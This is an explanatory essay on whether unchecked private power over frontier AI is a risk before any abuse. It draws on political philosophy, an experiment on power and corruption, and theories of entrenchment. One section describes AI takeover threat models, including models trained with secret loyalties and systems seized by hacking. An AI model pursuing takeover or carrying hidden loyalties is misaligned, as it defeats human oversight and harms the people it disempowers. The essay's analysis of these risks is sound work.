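# Unchecked private power over AI: why it is seen as a risk before any harm, and whether it would last

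## Who decides about powerful AI, and what makes power unchecked

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, build artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the time. They include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Inside each company, a few executives, founders and board members decide how to train its models, who may use them and what to tell the public about them. Some researchers and campaigners consider that control a risk in itself.

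Critics of private control over AI see a risk even if the people in charge mean well and have harmed nobody. An auditor reasons in a similar way on finding that one clerk both writes the cheques and reconciles the accounts. The auditor will report a weakness even if no money is missing, because the clerk could steal and the theft might be noticed only much later. The critics add two further claims. The first is that living at somebody else's discretion, which philosophers call domination, is objectionable in itself. The second is that power over AI becomes harder to take back the longer its holders have it, so people who wait for proof of abuse may get it too late to act on it. Both claims depend on which decisions are at issue and what it would take to check those decisions.

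### What frontier developers decide

Six kinds of decision now rest largely with the developers.

- What to train. In October 2026 the interviewer John Collison asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether training models for cybersecurity skill had been a mistake, and Altman, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, granted that there was a point to the question "who asked for this?"
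- When to release. Anthropic put a model of its powerful Mythos class on general sale in June 2026, less than three months after it had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for that, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).
- Who gets the strongest models. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names: as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets out, anyone may use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply for Mythos.
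- What values and rules a model follows. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced stronger safeguards to keep both companies' models, including those they use only internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- Which uses to refuse. The first public version of Fable came with safeguards that stop everyday programmers from using it to hack infrastructure or to ask about sensitive biological capabilities.
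- What to disclose. The December statement concerned weaknesses that the two companies had found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they chose to publish neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery.

The disclosure decision shows how much depends on the developer's judgement. In July 2026 Anthropic published detailed accounts of two cryptographic attacks, one on the digital signature scheme HAWK and the other on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. It explained in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that neither affected any system in use. The December findings did concern cryptography in use, and the companies held them back. Both choices look sensible, but the companies' own researchers made the discoveries, and the companies were the first to decide who else should know.

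The US government has made some of the decisions about who can use powerful AI. Within days of Fable's release in June 2026, it barred foreigners from using the model, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called chaotic. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. These interventions determined who could use a finished model and when, but developers still chose what to train and what rules to build in.

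### Power, checks and a test for "unchecked"

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. An actor can have this ability without using it. A chief executive who could overrule the company's safety staff but never has still holds that power, so a clean record cannot show whether the power exists.

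Formal power comes from law or a charter, while actual power comes from money, knowledge, force or being indispensable. Those who have one often lack the other. For example, a regulator may have the legal right to inspect a model but no staff who can understand what they find.

A check is a power, held by someone independent of the decision-maker, to block, reverse or punish a decision. If a chief executive can dismiss the head of the safety team at will, the team is not a check, however good its advice. Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to others who can impose consequences. A developer that publishes long safety reports is being open, but it is accountable only if some of the readers can penalize it for an unsatisfactory explanation, for example by fining it, suing it or dismissing its managers. Entrenchment is the process by which holders of power become steadily harder to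 remove or constrain, and it can be well under way while every check still works.

With these terms in hand, four questions give a simple test of whether power over a particular decision is unchecked:

1. Who can block the decision?
2. Who can learn of it, early enough to do something?
3. Who can remove the person who decides?
4. Could that person disable any of these safeguards?

The fourth question may matter most, because answers to the first three describe an arrangement only while nobody has a reason to fight it. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours warns in *Extreme power concentration* that power-seeking people in authority might simply remove the limits others have set once they become inconvenient. A board that can dismiss a chief executive is a weaker check if the chief executive can replace the board first, as some companies' voting structures allow.

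When Anthropic released Fable in June 2026, the government blocked access to the model. Everyone could learn of the release because the launch was public. Anthropic could argue with the Commerce Department but could not cancel the restrictions by itself. So there was a check on the company's power over this decision, at least for those few weeks.

How far that check extends is much less clear. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a "voluntary framework" under which the government reviews frontier models. Writers at Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order creates no mandatory licensing, and argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed it without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress. Two think tanks of different political leanings nevertheless came to much the same view, that developers need approval in practice. The Center for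 American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), had already described the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as the product of a preapproval regime in all but name. In October the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers or who has access to it. The government can evidently block a release, but outsiders cannot tell when it will or on what grounds.

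With the cryptographic discoveries, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Consultation is not a veto, but officials who strongly object to a publication probably have ways to influence the decision. The weak point is detection, because the government learned of the findings from the companies themselves. If they had kept quiet, outsiders would probably have found out only through a leak or if someone else had discovered the same weaknesses.

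Much of what the public knows about unreleased models also rests on the developers' word. In an interview that Axios published as *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman said "Take our word for it" about far more capable systems to come. California, New York and Illinois have begun to address this gap by enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such requirements help outsiders learn of a decision but do not by themselves let anyone stop it.

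Whether power is "unchecked" is a matter of degree, and it varies from one decision to the next within the same company. The evidence from 2026 suggests that outside checks are strongest when a company releases a model, because the model becomes visible and a government has something specific to forbid. They are weakest over internal decisions about what to train, which rules to build in, and how the company uses its own strongest models before anyone else has them.

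### Monopoly, misuse and AI takeover

Three other problems lie close to this one and call for different remedies.

Market monopoly concerns whether customers have other suppliers, and a choice of suppliers is not a check in the sense defined above. Parts of the AI industry are concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But a monopoly can be tightly controlled, as many water companies are. A company can also have strong rivals and still be accountable to nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI compete hard, but in December they issued a joint statement and withheld the same things, so a customer who disliked that decision would have changed nothing by switching between them. Competition may still disperse power in the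 long run.

Fable's safeguards address misuse by outsiders, such as criminals who use a model for hacking. But they also add to the developer's discretion, because it has to decide which requests are dangerous and which laboratories deserve the unrestricted version. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that Mythos lacks the cybersecurity and biology safeguards and goes only to authorised organisations. That may well be the safest way to distribute such a model, but it also lets a private company decide who may do certain kinds of research with the best tools. Measures against misuse can therefore conflict with measures against unchecked power, and a proposal that helps with one should be tested against the other.

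The third related risk is a takeover by AI systems that pursue their own goals. 80,000 Hours ranks it as the most pressing problem and treats the concentration of power among people separately, though it notes that some of the same dynamics could lead to either. An AI workforce able to overpower a government could do so for its own ends or on the orders of whoever controls it. The cases differ in whose aims the systems carry out. A model could be trained to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Such a model might look from outside like a machine acting alone, but it would belong with the human problem because there is a person behind it to hold to account. Making AI systems reliably obedient reduces the danger of takeover but not the danger from the person they obey.

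### When concentration counts as extreme

Some writers are concerned only with a much worse situation than a company having too much discretion. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions that must all hold. AI must enable a single actor or a small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. The disempowerment must also become structurally entrenched, in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

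The ordinary worry about unchecked power does not depend on the conditions in Stead and Hobbs's definition. Suppose a developer quietly tilts its model's answers on a political question, journalists find out a year later, and the company backs down. Many people would call this a serious abuse of unchecked power, but it does not meet the definition, because most people kept their political standing and the episode ended. The requirement that the power actually be used is a sharper difference. Stead and Hobbs hold that AI-derived power causes harm only once it is exercised in a way that disempowers others, which anyone who objects to domination denies. Their definition therefore excludes the developer with a clean record, the case that makes the subject puzzling.

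No company meets the standard today. 80,000 Hours, which is concerned about a similar outcome, notes that no company earns even 1% of world economic output and that no single institution makes all the important decisions, "not even the most powerful government in the world". It adds that a group that used AI to seize control of one government might still be far from that outcome.

A strict definition keeps analysts from treating every large company as a threat to civilisation and helps them choose which dangers to work on first. But the third condition is irreversibility, so an observer who waits until all three hold has, by definition, waited too long. Prevention has to start from the milder signs covered by the four questions, namely decisions that nobody outside can block or see, and deciders whom nobody can remove.

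An unchecked decision does not necessarily lead towards the extreme case, and anyone who claims that it does needs to explain how. Stead and Hobbs outline three ways in which unequal access to AI software could take an actor there. A company or country might build up a lead gradually, or gain one rapidly through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress becomes much faster. Or someone might take control suddenly by hacking the systems, giving them particular loyalties or seizing them by force. People who find the present arrangement uncomfortable and people who find it dangerous still disagree mainly about how likely any of these is.

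### The worry from inside the companies

The heads of the companies voice the concern too. On 23 August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a future in which a few companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears*). He suggested this might happen because people who are frightened of AI escaping human control feel a need to protect the world and conclude that "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took the remark as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for more government regulation.

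Altman once told Tucker Carlson that he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a handful of people or companies, but had come to expect a great levelling up of people instead, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. But by September 2026 he was naming concentrated power and a loss of control over AI as the two things that could derail AI progress, and he welcomed a federal safety framework, according to *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026).

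His remarks are decent evidence that the worry isn't limited to outsiders who dislike the industry. They are weaker evidence of which remedies he would accept, since it is easy to warn about concentrated power when the apparent target is a rival. Wheatley adds that OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, which anyone can download and run, but keeps its most powerful ones closed. The people who are supposed to control the future still use those closed models on OpenAI's terms.

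## Why unchecked power is objected to before it is abused

People object to power that nobody has yet abused for two separate reasons. The argument from risk is that somebody will probably misuse the power sooner or later, whoever holds it today, so checks should be in place beforehand. The argument from standing is that domination is already objectionable, even if the misuse never comes. Years of good conduct weaken the argument from risk somewhat, because they are evidence about the people in charge, but they do not weaken the argument from standing. Critics of AI companies often switch between the two arguments without distinguishing them, and a reply that defeats one may not affect the other.

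### The argument from risk

Montesquieu made the classic statement of this objection in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He wrote that "constant experience" shows that anyone with power is apt to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. He made no exception for good people, since "virtue itself has need of limits". His remedy was to set power against power, with different people making laws, carrying them out and judging individual cases. A judge who also made the laws would have arbitrary control over the life and liberty of everyone who came to court.

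An AI company typically holds private versions of legislative, executive and judicial power. It writes the usage rules for its models, enforces them by refusing requests or closing accounts, and decides any appeal itself. A closed account is much less serious than a criminal conviction, but Montesquieu warned against this same combination of powers in one body.

James Madison took up the idea in 1788 in *Federalist 47, 48 and 51*, newspaper essays defending the proposed US constitution. He called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether the holders were hereditary, self-appointed or elected. This definition depends only on how power is distributed, so even a mild ruler could be a tyrant. Madison also doubted that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", would hold by themselves. He thought each officeholder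 needed both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. For that, he argued, officeholders should have as little say as possible in appointing one another and should not depend on one another for their pay. An AI company's safety committee would meet neither condition if the chief executive picked and paid its members.

Madison was writing about governments, but in *Federalist, no. 51* he remarked that people use rival interests to make up for the lack of better motives in all human affairs, "private as well as public". He also considered a different safeguard, a hereditary or self-appointed authority that stands above society and protects the weak. He thought this precarious because an authority that answers to nobody may just as well side with the oppressors. Defenders of careful AI developers have to answer this objection.

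Lord Acton, the English historian, wrote the most famous line on the subject in an April 1887 letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Acton thought that his fellow historian Mandell Creighton was judging popes and kings too kindly, and replied that any presumption should run against holders of power, "increasing as the power increases". No court had been able to try these rulers, so he believed historians had to. Acton was writing about how historians should judge rulers, and people who cite the letter as advice on designing institutions are stretching it.

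He also claimed that power makes its holders worse, which Montesquieu and Madison do not need to assume. Madison's argument requires only the weaker premises that some rulers will be bad and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones.

### Twenty years at three per cent

The argument from risk does not depend on thinking badly of anyone in particular, because even a small yearly chance of abuse adds up over time. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the person who controls a powerful AI system, or a successor, seriously abuses that control. This figure is invented for illustration, and nobody has a good estimate. If *p* is the yearly chance, the chance of at least one abuse in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 20 years that gives 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%.

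If a check stops four abuses in five, the yearly chance of abuse falls to 0.6% and the chance over 20 years to about 11%.

| Case | Chance of at least one abuse in 20 years |
|---|---|
| 3% a year, no check | 46% |
| 3% a year, a check stops four in five | 11% |
| 1% a year, no check | 18% |
| 3% a year, the check works for ten years and then fails | 31% |

The controller with no check is more dangerous than the one with a check, despite being three times as trustworthy. Montesquieu and Madison made much the same comparison when they put institutions ahead of character. In the last case, the check fails halfway through, perhaps because the controller has disabled it, and most of its benefit is lost.

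This calculation makes the strong assumption that the chance of abuse is independent and identical every year, whereas people differ. If half of all possible controllers would never abuse their power and the other half have a 6% chance of doing so each year, the average chance in the first year is still 3%, but the chance over 20 years drops to about 35%. Each year without abuse makes it more likely that the present controller is one who would never abuse the power, but it is much weaker evidence about a successor.

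The sum also leaves out the harm checks do when they sometimes block good decisions, and it treats all abuses as equally bad. A check that does more harm than good when abuses are minor and easy to repair may be worth having when they are serious and hard to repair.

### An experiment on whether power corrupts

Acton's stronger claim is hard to test on real rulers because it is difficult to tell whether power corrupted them or whether corrupt people sought power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by assigning power at random.

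The first experiment involved 478 business students at a Swiss university, 162 of whom were made leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide real money with followers who sat in the same room and had no say. A leader could keep the default split, give up 10 points so that the followers gained 20, or take an antisocial option that brought the leader 50 extra points and cost the followers 60 in total. To vary the leaders' power, the researchers gave them either one follower or three, and in half of the conditions added a fourth option that brought the leader 150 extra points and cost the followers 180.

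In the researchers' statistical model, a leader with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of choosing an antisocial option. Adding followers alone raised that chance to 61%, adding a fourth option alone raised it to 59%, and adding both raised it to 78%.

In the second experiment, participants said what a responsible leader ought to do before anyone knew who would lead. Only about 3% named the antisocial option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Then 168 of the participants led groups over fifteen rounds. A random 72 of them received two more followers after the fifth round and the very antisocial option after the tenth. Bendahan and colleagues found that, among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who had scored high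 on honesty in a personality test behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not measurably protect them from the effect of more power. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone.

These are large effects, but the setting was artificial. The leaders were about 21 years old, played for an average of $59 in the second experiment, and could not be caught or punished. The researchers point out that the harm to each follower shrank from 60 points to 20 as followers were added, so leaders may have felt that they were hurting nobody very much. The fourth option also paid leaders three times as much as the ordinary antisocial one, so it gave them more temptation as well as more power.

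The more serious limit here is that the experiment varied how much power leaders had but gave all of them complete discretion, so it can't show how much a check would help. It modestly supports the idea that the yearly chance of abuse is not a fixed trait of the person in charge and may rise as that person's power grows. Even among the leaders whose power never grew, who were ordinary people with very little power, more than half broke their own rule at least once.

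### The argument from standing

Unlike the preceding arguments, the argument from standing would apply even if we were certain that the controller would always behave well. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit, who works in the republican tradition, a line of thought about freedom that dates back to Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

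The standard example is a slave whose kindly master has every legal right to whip him but never does, and lets him do more or less as he likes. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, this slave would be largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on this definition, he would become freer if he gradually learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so that the master interfered less and less. Most people would say that his life gets easier while his freedom stays the same. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

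Pettit makes the same point with doors. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that a person is free in a choice when every option is an open door, including the options they don't want. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper. If someone can shut any door at will, people need the doorkeeper's permission to walk through, even if the doors stay open.

*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this tradition to AI, takes its definition of domination from an earlier paper of Pettit's. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, can do so with impunity and at will, and can do so in choices that the other would otherwise be in a position to make. Each of these three conditions comes in degrees, so domination does too. In Pettit's account, a person can interfere with a choice by removing an option, by attaching a penalty that makes it a different and worse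 option, or by misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation.

Pettit's practical test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People who differ in wealth and influence can still pass it. Montesquieu came close to this idea when he wrote that under a free government "one man need not be afraid of another", so the two arguments share a source, though they now serve different purposes.

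### An assistant used by a billion people

Take a company whose AI assistant a billion people use, and suppose that its managers can change the assistant's rules overnight.

When an AI assistant refuses a user's request, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) treats the assistant as only the means of any coercion. The agent is the company, or more exactly whoever inside it can order the change. Pettit counts corporate bodies among possible dominators, so it makes no difference here that a company is not a person.

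The company also has the capacity to interfere, in all three forms. It could remove an option by having the assistant refuse to help anyone organise a trade union. It could attach a penalty by offering that help only to users who pay more or hand over identity papers. It could misrepresent the options by having the assistant play down one party's policies when users ask how to vote. A landlord or an employer can do some of these things to a few thousand people, but the company can reach a billion with a single change to the assistant's rules.

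Under Pettit's definition, whether the company can do this at will and with impunity depends on how much difficulty and danger it would face, which varies with the type of change. Consumer and data-protection law forbids some changes. Journalists may notice others, staff may refuse or leak, and customers may go elsewhere. Users would discover an open refusal to help with union work within hours. A slight political tilt is far harder to spot, and almost the only obstacle to it is the consciences of the people who would have to build it.

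It also matters which choices are affected. Pettit would protect only the basic liberties that people need to function in their society, such as freedom of thought, speech and association and the freedom to change jobs. A company that stopped its assistant from writing limericks would not dominate anyone in a way that matters. Stopping it from helping someone look for work or find out what a law says would be more serious, especially where most other people have that help.

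Finally, the eyeball test can give different results for two users of the same assistant. A freelance translator who does all her work through an account that the company can close without a hearing has good reason to be careful about what she types, while a retired man who asks the assistant for recipes does not. The company and its rules are the same in both cases, so how far it dominates someone depends on that person's relationship with it and cannot be judged from the company's size.

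A refusal doesn't by itself amount to domination. In an example of Pettit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can frustrate her, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. An assistant whose user has asked it not to discuss betting odds is in Bob's position when it refuses to discuss them. If the company imposes the same refusal on its own authority, the user has no control over it.

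### From states to firms

Most of these writers were thinking of governments, which can imprison people. An AI company cannot, and its customers signed up voluntarily, so the argument might seem not to apply to it at all.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects the general form of this reply in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. It is private when the people under orders have no say in it and no right to hold it accountable. Her main example is the American workplace, where an employer can often dismiss workers for what they say or do on their own time. She lists four ways to protect people under any government, public or private: a right to leave, the rule of law, guaranteed rights, and a voice in decisions. She thinks employees in most firms have the right to leave and some of the rule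 of law, but very little of the other two.

The company behind an AI assistant has a weaker form of an employer's power over its users. It does not tell them how to spend the day and cannot cut off their wages, but it sets the terms alone, can change them alone, and seldom gives users a vote. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, also speaks of private governance and explains more precisely when it endangers people's rights. The risk is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and cannot be effectively reviewed. He does not treat size as wrong in itself, which seems right, since a very large company that sold something trivial would meet none of these conditions.

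The law gives people less protection against companies than against states. As Marciniak notes, the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it does not let people bring a direct claim over every private business decision. A citizen can invoke free expression against a ministry that censors her, but a user whose AI assistant stops answering questions on a subject usually has to turn to contract, consumer or data-protection law.

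The republican view leaves room for companies to have discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the US central bank, whose considerable discretion need not reduce anyone's freedom, provided the bank remains answerable to a shared understanding of its goals and methods. Decisions must be contestable, meaning that the people affected can effectively challenge them. Republican writing on democracy sets three requirements for this: decision-makers must give reasons that others can debate in public, everyone affected must have an equal opportunity to object, and there must be an impartial forum to hear the objections.

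A company could satisfy the first part by publishing its reasons for each rule change, and the second by taking individual users' views as seriously as those of large corporate customers. Neither step would check the company's power, but an independent forum that could reverse its decisions would.

A right of review can also exist on paper without giving its holders any actual power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes this point about a future governed by superintelligent systems. It argues that existing unelected bodies avoid dominating people only to the extent that those they answer to can monitor, contest and override them in practice.

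Republicans also do not have to hold that non-domination outweighs everything else. Parents have considerable arbitrary power over their children, but few people want to abolish families for that reason. Children's rights still improved matters by removing some of that power while leaving the rest of family life intact. Similarly, an AI company may need to block a dangerous use immediately, without a hearing, but it can still let someone else review the decision a week later.

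On balance, the argument from risk carries over to firms almost entirely, because it depends only on how much harm a bad controller could do and how hard it is to tell good controllers from bad ones. The argument from standing carries over only in part, because it is strong for people who depend on a service and have nowhere to appeal, but weak for casual users.

### Does anything matter besides the probability of interference?

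Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the older view that freedom is the absence of interference, and they deny that the kindly master is a counterexample to it. They hold that a person is free to the extent that others are unlikely to interfere, counting all the combinations of actions the person might want to take. By that measure, an ordinary kindly master does make his slave unfree, because the slave cannot both insult him and expect to be left alone. But in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours and wants only to live by himself in the hills. Pettit's account seems to imply that the neighbours are unfree, whereas Kramer thinks they have lost no freedom.

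Carter and Shnayderman (2019) raise a related objection to a neighbouring theory in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*. They argue that if the mere possibility of a constraint takes away freedom, however improbable the constraint, then unfreedom is everywhere and the theory's ideal of freedom is useless.

Pettit's reply is that there are two ways to make interference unlikely, and that they are not equally good. One can give the slave a nicer master, or one can make the master less of a master. A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement:

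chance of interference = chance that the controller wants to interfere × chance of succeeding if so.

Carter and Kramer care about the product of the two factors, while Pettit cares mainly about the second, which measures what would happen if the controller's wishes changed. In the 20-year sum, the check cut the second factor to a fifth and did not change the controller's wishes. Replacing the controller with somebody five times as virtuous would have produced the same 11%. Carter and Kramer would therefore have no reason, on grounds of freedom, to prefer either arrangement, but Pettit would prefer the check.

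The example of slavery supports Pettit and the gentle giant supports Kramer, and it is hard to see a decisive argument for either side. The dispute matters less for AI companies than one might expect. Outsiders cannot show that the first factor is close to zero, because they can't read a chief executive's mind and don't know who the next one will be. Someone who sides with Carter and Kramer can therefore still accept the whole argument from risk. They give up only the claim that a proven saint in charge of the assistant would still be wronging its users.

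### Could anybody ever be free of domination?

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's ideal contradicts itself. To be free from domination by their government, the people must have the power to resist it. But a people strong enough to resist a government is also strong enough to overpower any one person, so individuals face domination either by the state or by their fellow citizens. Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), similarly argues that under any arrangement, enough other people could interfere with your choices if they joined forces. He concludes that the real complaint is about inferiority, meaning that some people rank above others, rather than about mere exposure to power.

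Pettit answers that the people cannot turn their power to overthrow a government on a chosen victim, because that power depends on very wide support, which they could muster only for complaints against the government. Critics may object that this is too quick, since majorities have often persecuted minorities. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, is more cautious. He thinks that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to settle the matter.

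Even if Simpson is right that nobody can escape domination completely, exposure to power can still vary in degree. To harm one person, a million strangers would have to find each other, agree on a plan and mostly stick to it. A chief executive who wanted to change the assistant might need to persuade only a dozen employees. Pettit's definition already allows for this difference, because it includes the difficulty and danger the interferer would face.

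If republicans answer that the difficulty of interfering is what counts, Carter and Kramer can ask why difficulty should matter except by making interference less likely. The best reply is probably that difficulty protects people whatever the powerful want, whereas interference may be unlikely only because the powerful do not currently want to interfere. Kolodny's objection to unchecked power does not need this reply, because he objects to some people ranking above others. If a handful of people set the rules of a service on which everyone else relies, and nobody can require them to listen, they rank above the rest.

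### "Customers can leave"

Users of an assistant can cancel, a protection that slaves and most subjects of a state lack. Republicans value being able to leave. Pettit counts the freedom to change jobs among the basic liberties and wants the law to make divorce possible, since a worker or spouse who can go has less reason to defer. Some republicans also think that well-ordered markets reduce domination. A user who can choose among three comparable assistants and easily move files between them is much better protected than the translator who has only one.

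Anderson answers that a right to leave does not by itself change what people are leaving. She observes that Mussolini was no less a dictator because Italians could emigrate. How much the right protects people depends on how hard it is to leave and what the alternatives are. Marciniak points out that a customer who has fitted data, working habits, security procedures and staff training to one provider may find a move expensive, and that apparently separate models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip. Rivals may also act alike, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over their cryptographic findings.

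Exit also works only against changes that people can see. Customers leave over a price rise, but not over a slant they haven't noticed, so the threat of leaving is weakest against the interference that is easiest to hide. Some of the people affected are not customers and have no subscription to cancel. A job applicant, for example, does not choose the assistant that an employer uses to sort applications.

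## Why power tends to last and checks tend to weaken

Customers who leave, staff who refuse and courts that object may be able to restrain a company today but not in twenty years. The earlier 20-year example assumed that a check might fail halfway through. Sociologists, political scientists and economists have studied how such failures happen for more than a century, mostly in political parties, trade unions, welfare programmes and farming societies. They have found several ways in which holding power makes it easier to keep, but also a few conditions under which other people have taken it back.

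### The iron law of oligarchy

The German sociologist Robert Michels was active from 1902 to 1907 in Germany's Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party in the world with a million members. Its members wanted democracy inside the party as well as in the country. In *Political Parties* (1911), Michels argued that a small group of officials ran the party anyway, and that any large organisation would go the same way. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* treats his line "Who says organization says oligarchy" as the summary of his "iron law".

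Michels argued that a party with a million members cannot meet to decide everything, so it appoints full-time officials. The officials learn election law, budgeting, negotiation and the party's own procedures, which a member with a factory job has no time to learn. After some years, dismissing them would hurt the party. Michels noticed that leaders could often get their way just by offering to resign.

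Officials also control information. They edit the party newspapers, set the agenda of meetings and decide what to report, so a challenger has to reach members through channels the incumbents run. Most members are passive. They stay away from meetings, and they are glad that others do the work and somewhat grateful to them.

The officials have a strong motive to stay, since a metalworker who has become a party secretary does not want to go back to the foundry. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) also makes this point about social mobility, and accepts that professional staff at least tend to dominate large parties. That claim is much weaker than Michels's iron law of oligarchy, and much easier to defend.

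In this account, nobody has to be dishonest. The members keep all their formal power, including the right to vote the leaders out, but the leaders gain actual power because they are hard to replace. Anyone who relied on the party's rulebook to answer "Who can remove the person who decides?", one of the four questions about unchecked power, would be falsely reassured.

### A union that stayed democratic

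The best-known counterexample to Michels's iron law of oligarchy is the International Typographical Union, a printers' union in which two active parties competed for office and members repeatedly voted sitting leaders out. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset studied it with Martin Trow and James Coleman for *Union Democracy* (1956), which AcaWiki's *Union democracy* describes as an extended rebuttal of the iron law. Lipset had been a socialist activist as a student and, according to *The young Lipset on the iron law of oligarchy*, wanted to understand why left-wing governments so often failed to carry out their reforms, which led him to Michels and then to the union.

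Lipset, Trow and Coleman attribute this to unusual features of printing. Printers earned nearly as much as their union's officers, so a defeated president could return to the print shop without much loss. Many worked at night and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports leagues that the leadership did not run. Opponents of the leadership could therefore spread their views without relying on its newspapers, and they had practice running organisations. The union had also grown out of local unions that kept considerable independence.

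The printers were a lasting exception, which is enough to refute a law that allows none. They had a second group of people who were able to govern, had their own sources of information and could survive losing an election. But the three sociologists thought that few other unions met these conditions, so their study gives little reason to hope that a democratic constitution will be enough.

### Path dependence and the urn

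Michels explained why particular leaders stay in power. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, asked more generally why societies find it hard to change course. He defines path dependence narrowly, as a process in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

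He illustrates it with a Pólya urn, a large urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

If the first ball drawn is red, the red share rises from 50% to 67%. If the urn later holds 100 balls, half of them red, another red draw raises the share only to about 50.5%, and with 1,000 balls, only to about 50.05%. The share eventually settles, but nobody can predict where. At the start, every final share is equally likely, but after a single red draw, red has a three-in-four chance of ending up in the majority.

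Correction also gets harder as the urn fills. To restore an even split, someone has to add six black balls when the urn holds eight red and two black, but 600 when it holds 800 red and 200 black.

The urn shows why a lead lasts, but not why it would grow. If eight of the ten balls are red, the next draw is red four times in five, and the red share stays at 80% on average. Pierson adds a mechanism special to politics, in which people with authority can change the rules to give themselves more authority, so small differences in resources may widen dramatically. In the urn, this would be like letting the owner of the red balls decide that each red draw adds two red balls.

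Pierson also argues that as the imbalance grows, the stronger side has less need to use its power openly, because the weaker side expects to lose and stops trying. If he is right, a long period without open use of power is poor evidence that the power is harmless.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that harmful lock-in should be rare, because investors who see a better long-run option can profit by backing it. Pierson grants that this argument has some force in markets but thinks it has much less in politics. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result, and politicians seldom gain from repairs whose benefits arrive after they have left office. When an adviser urged David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, he declined to spend political capital on a problem expected in 2010, which he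 called "some other guy's problem". People who create institutions also deliberately make them hard to change, so that their rivals can't undo them. This resistance to change protects good checks as well as entrenched power.

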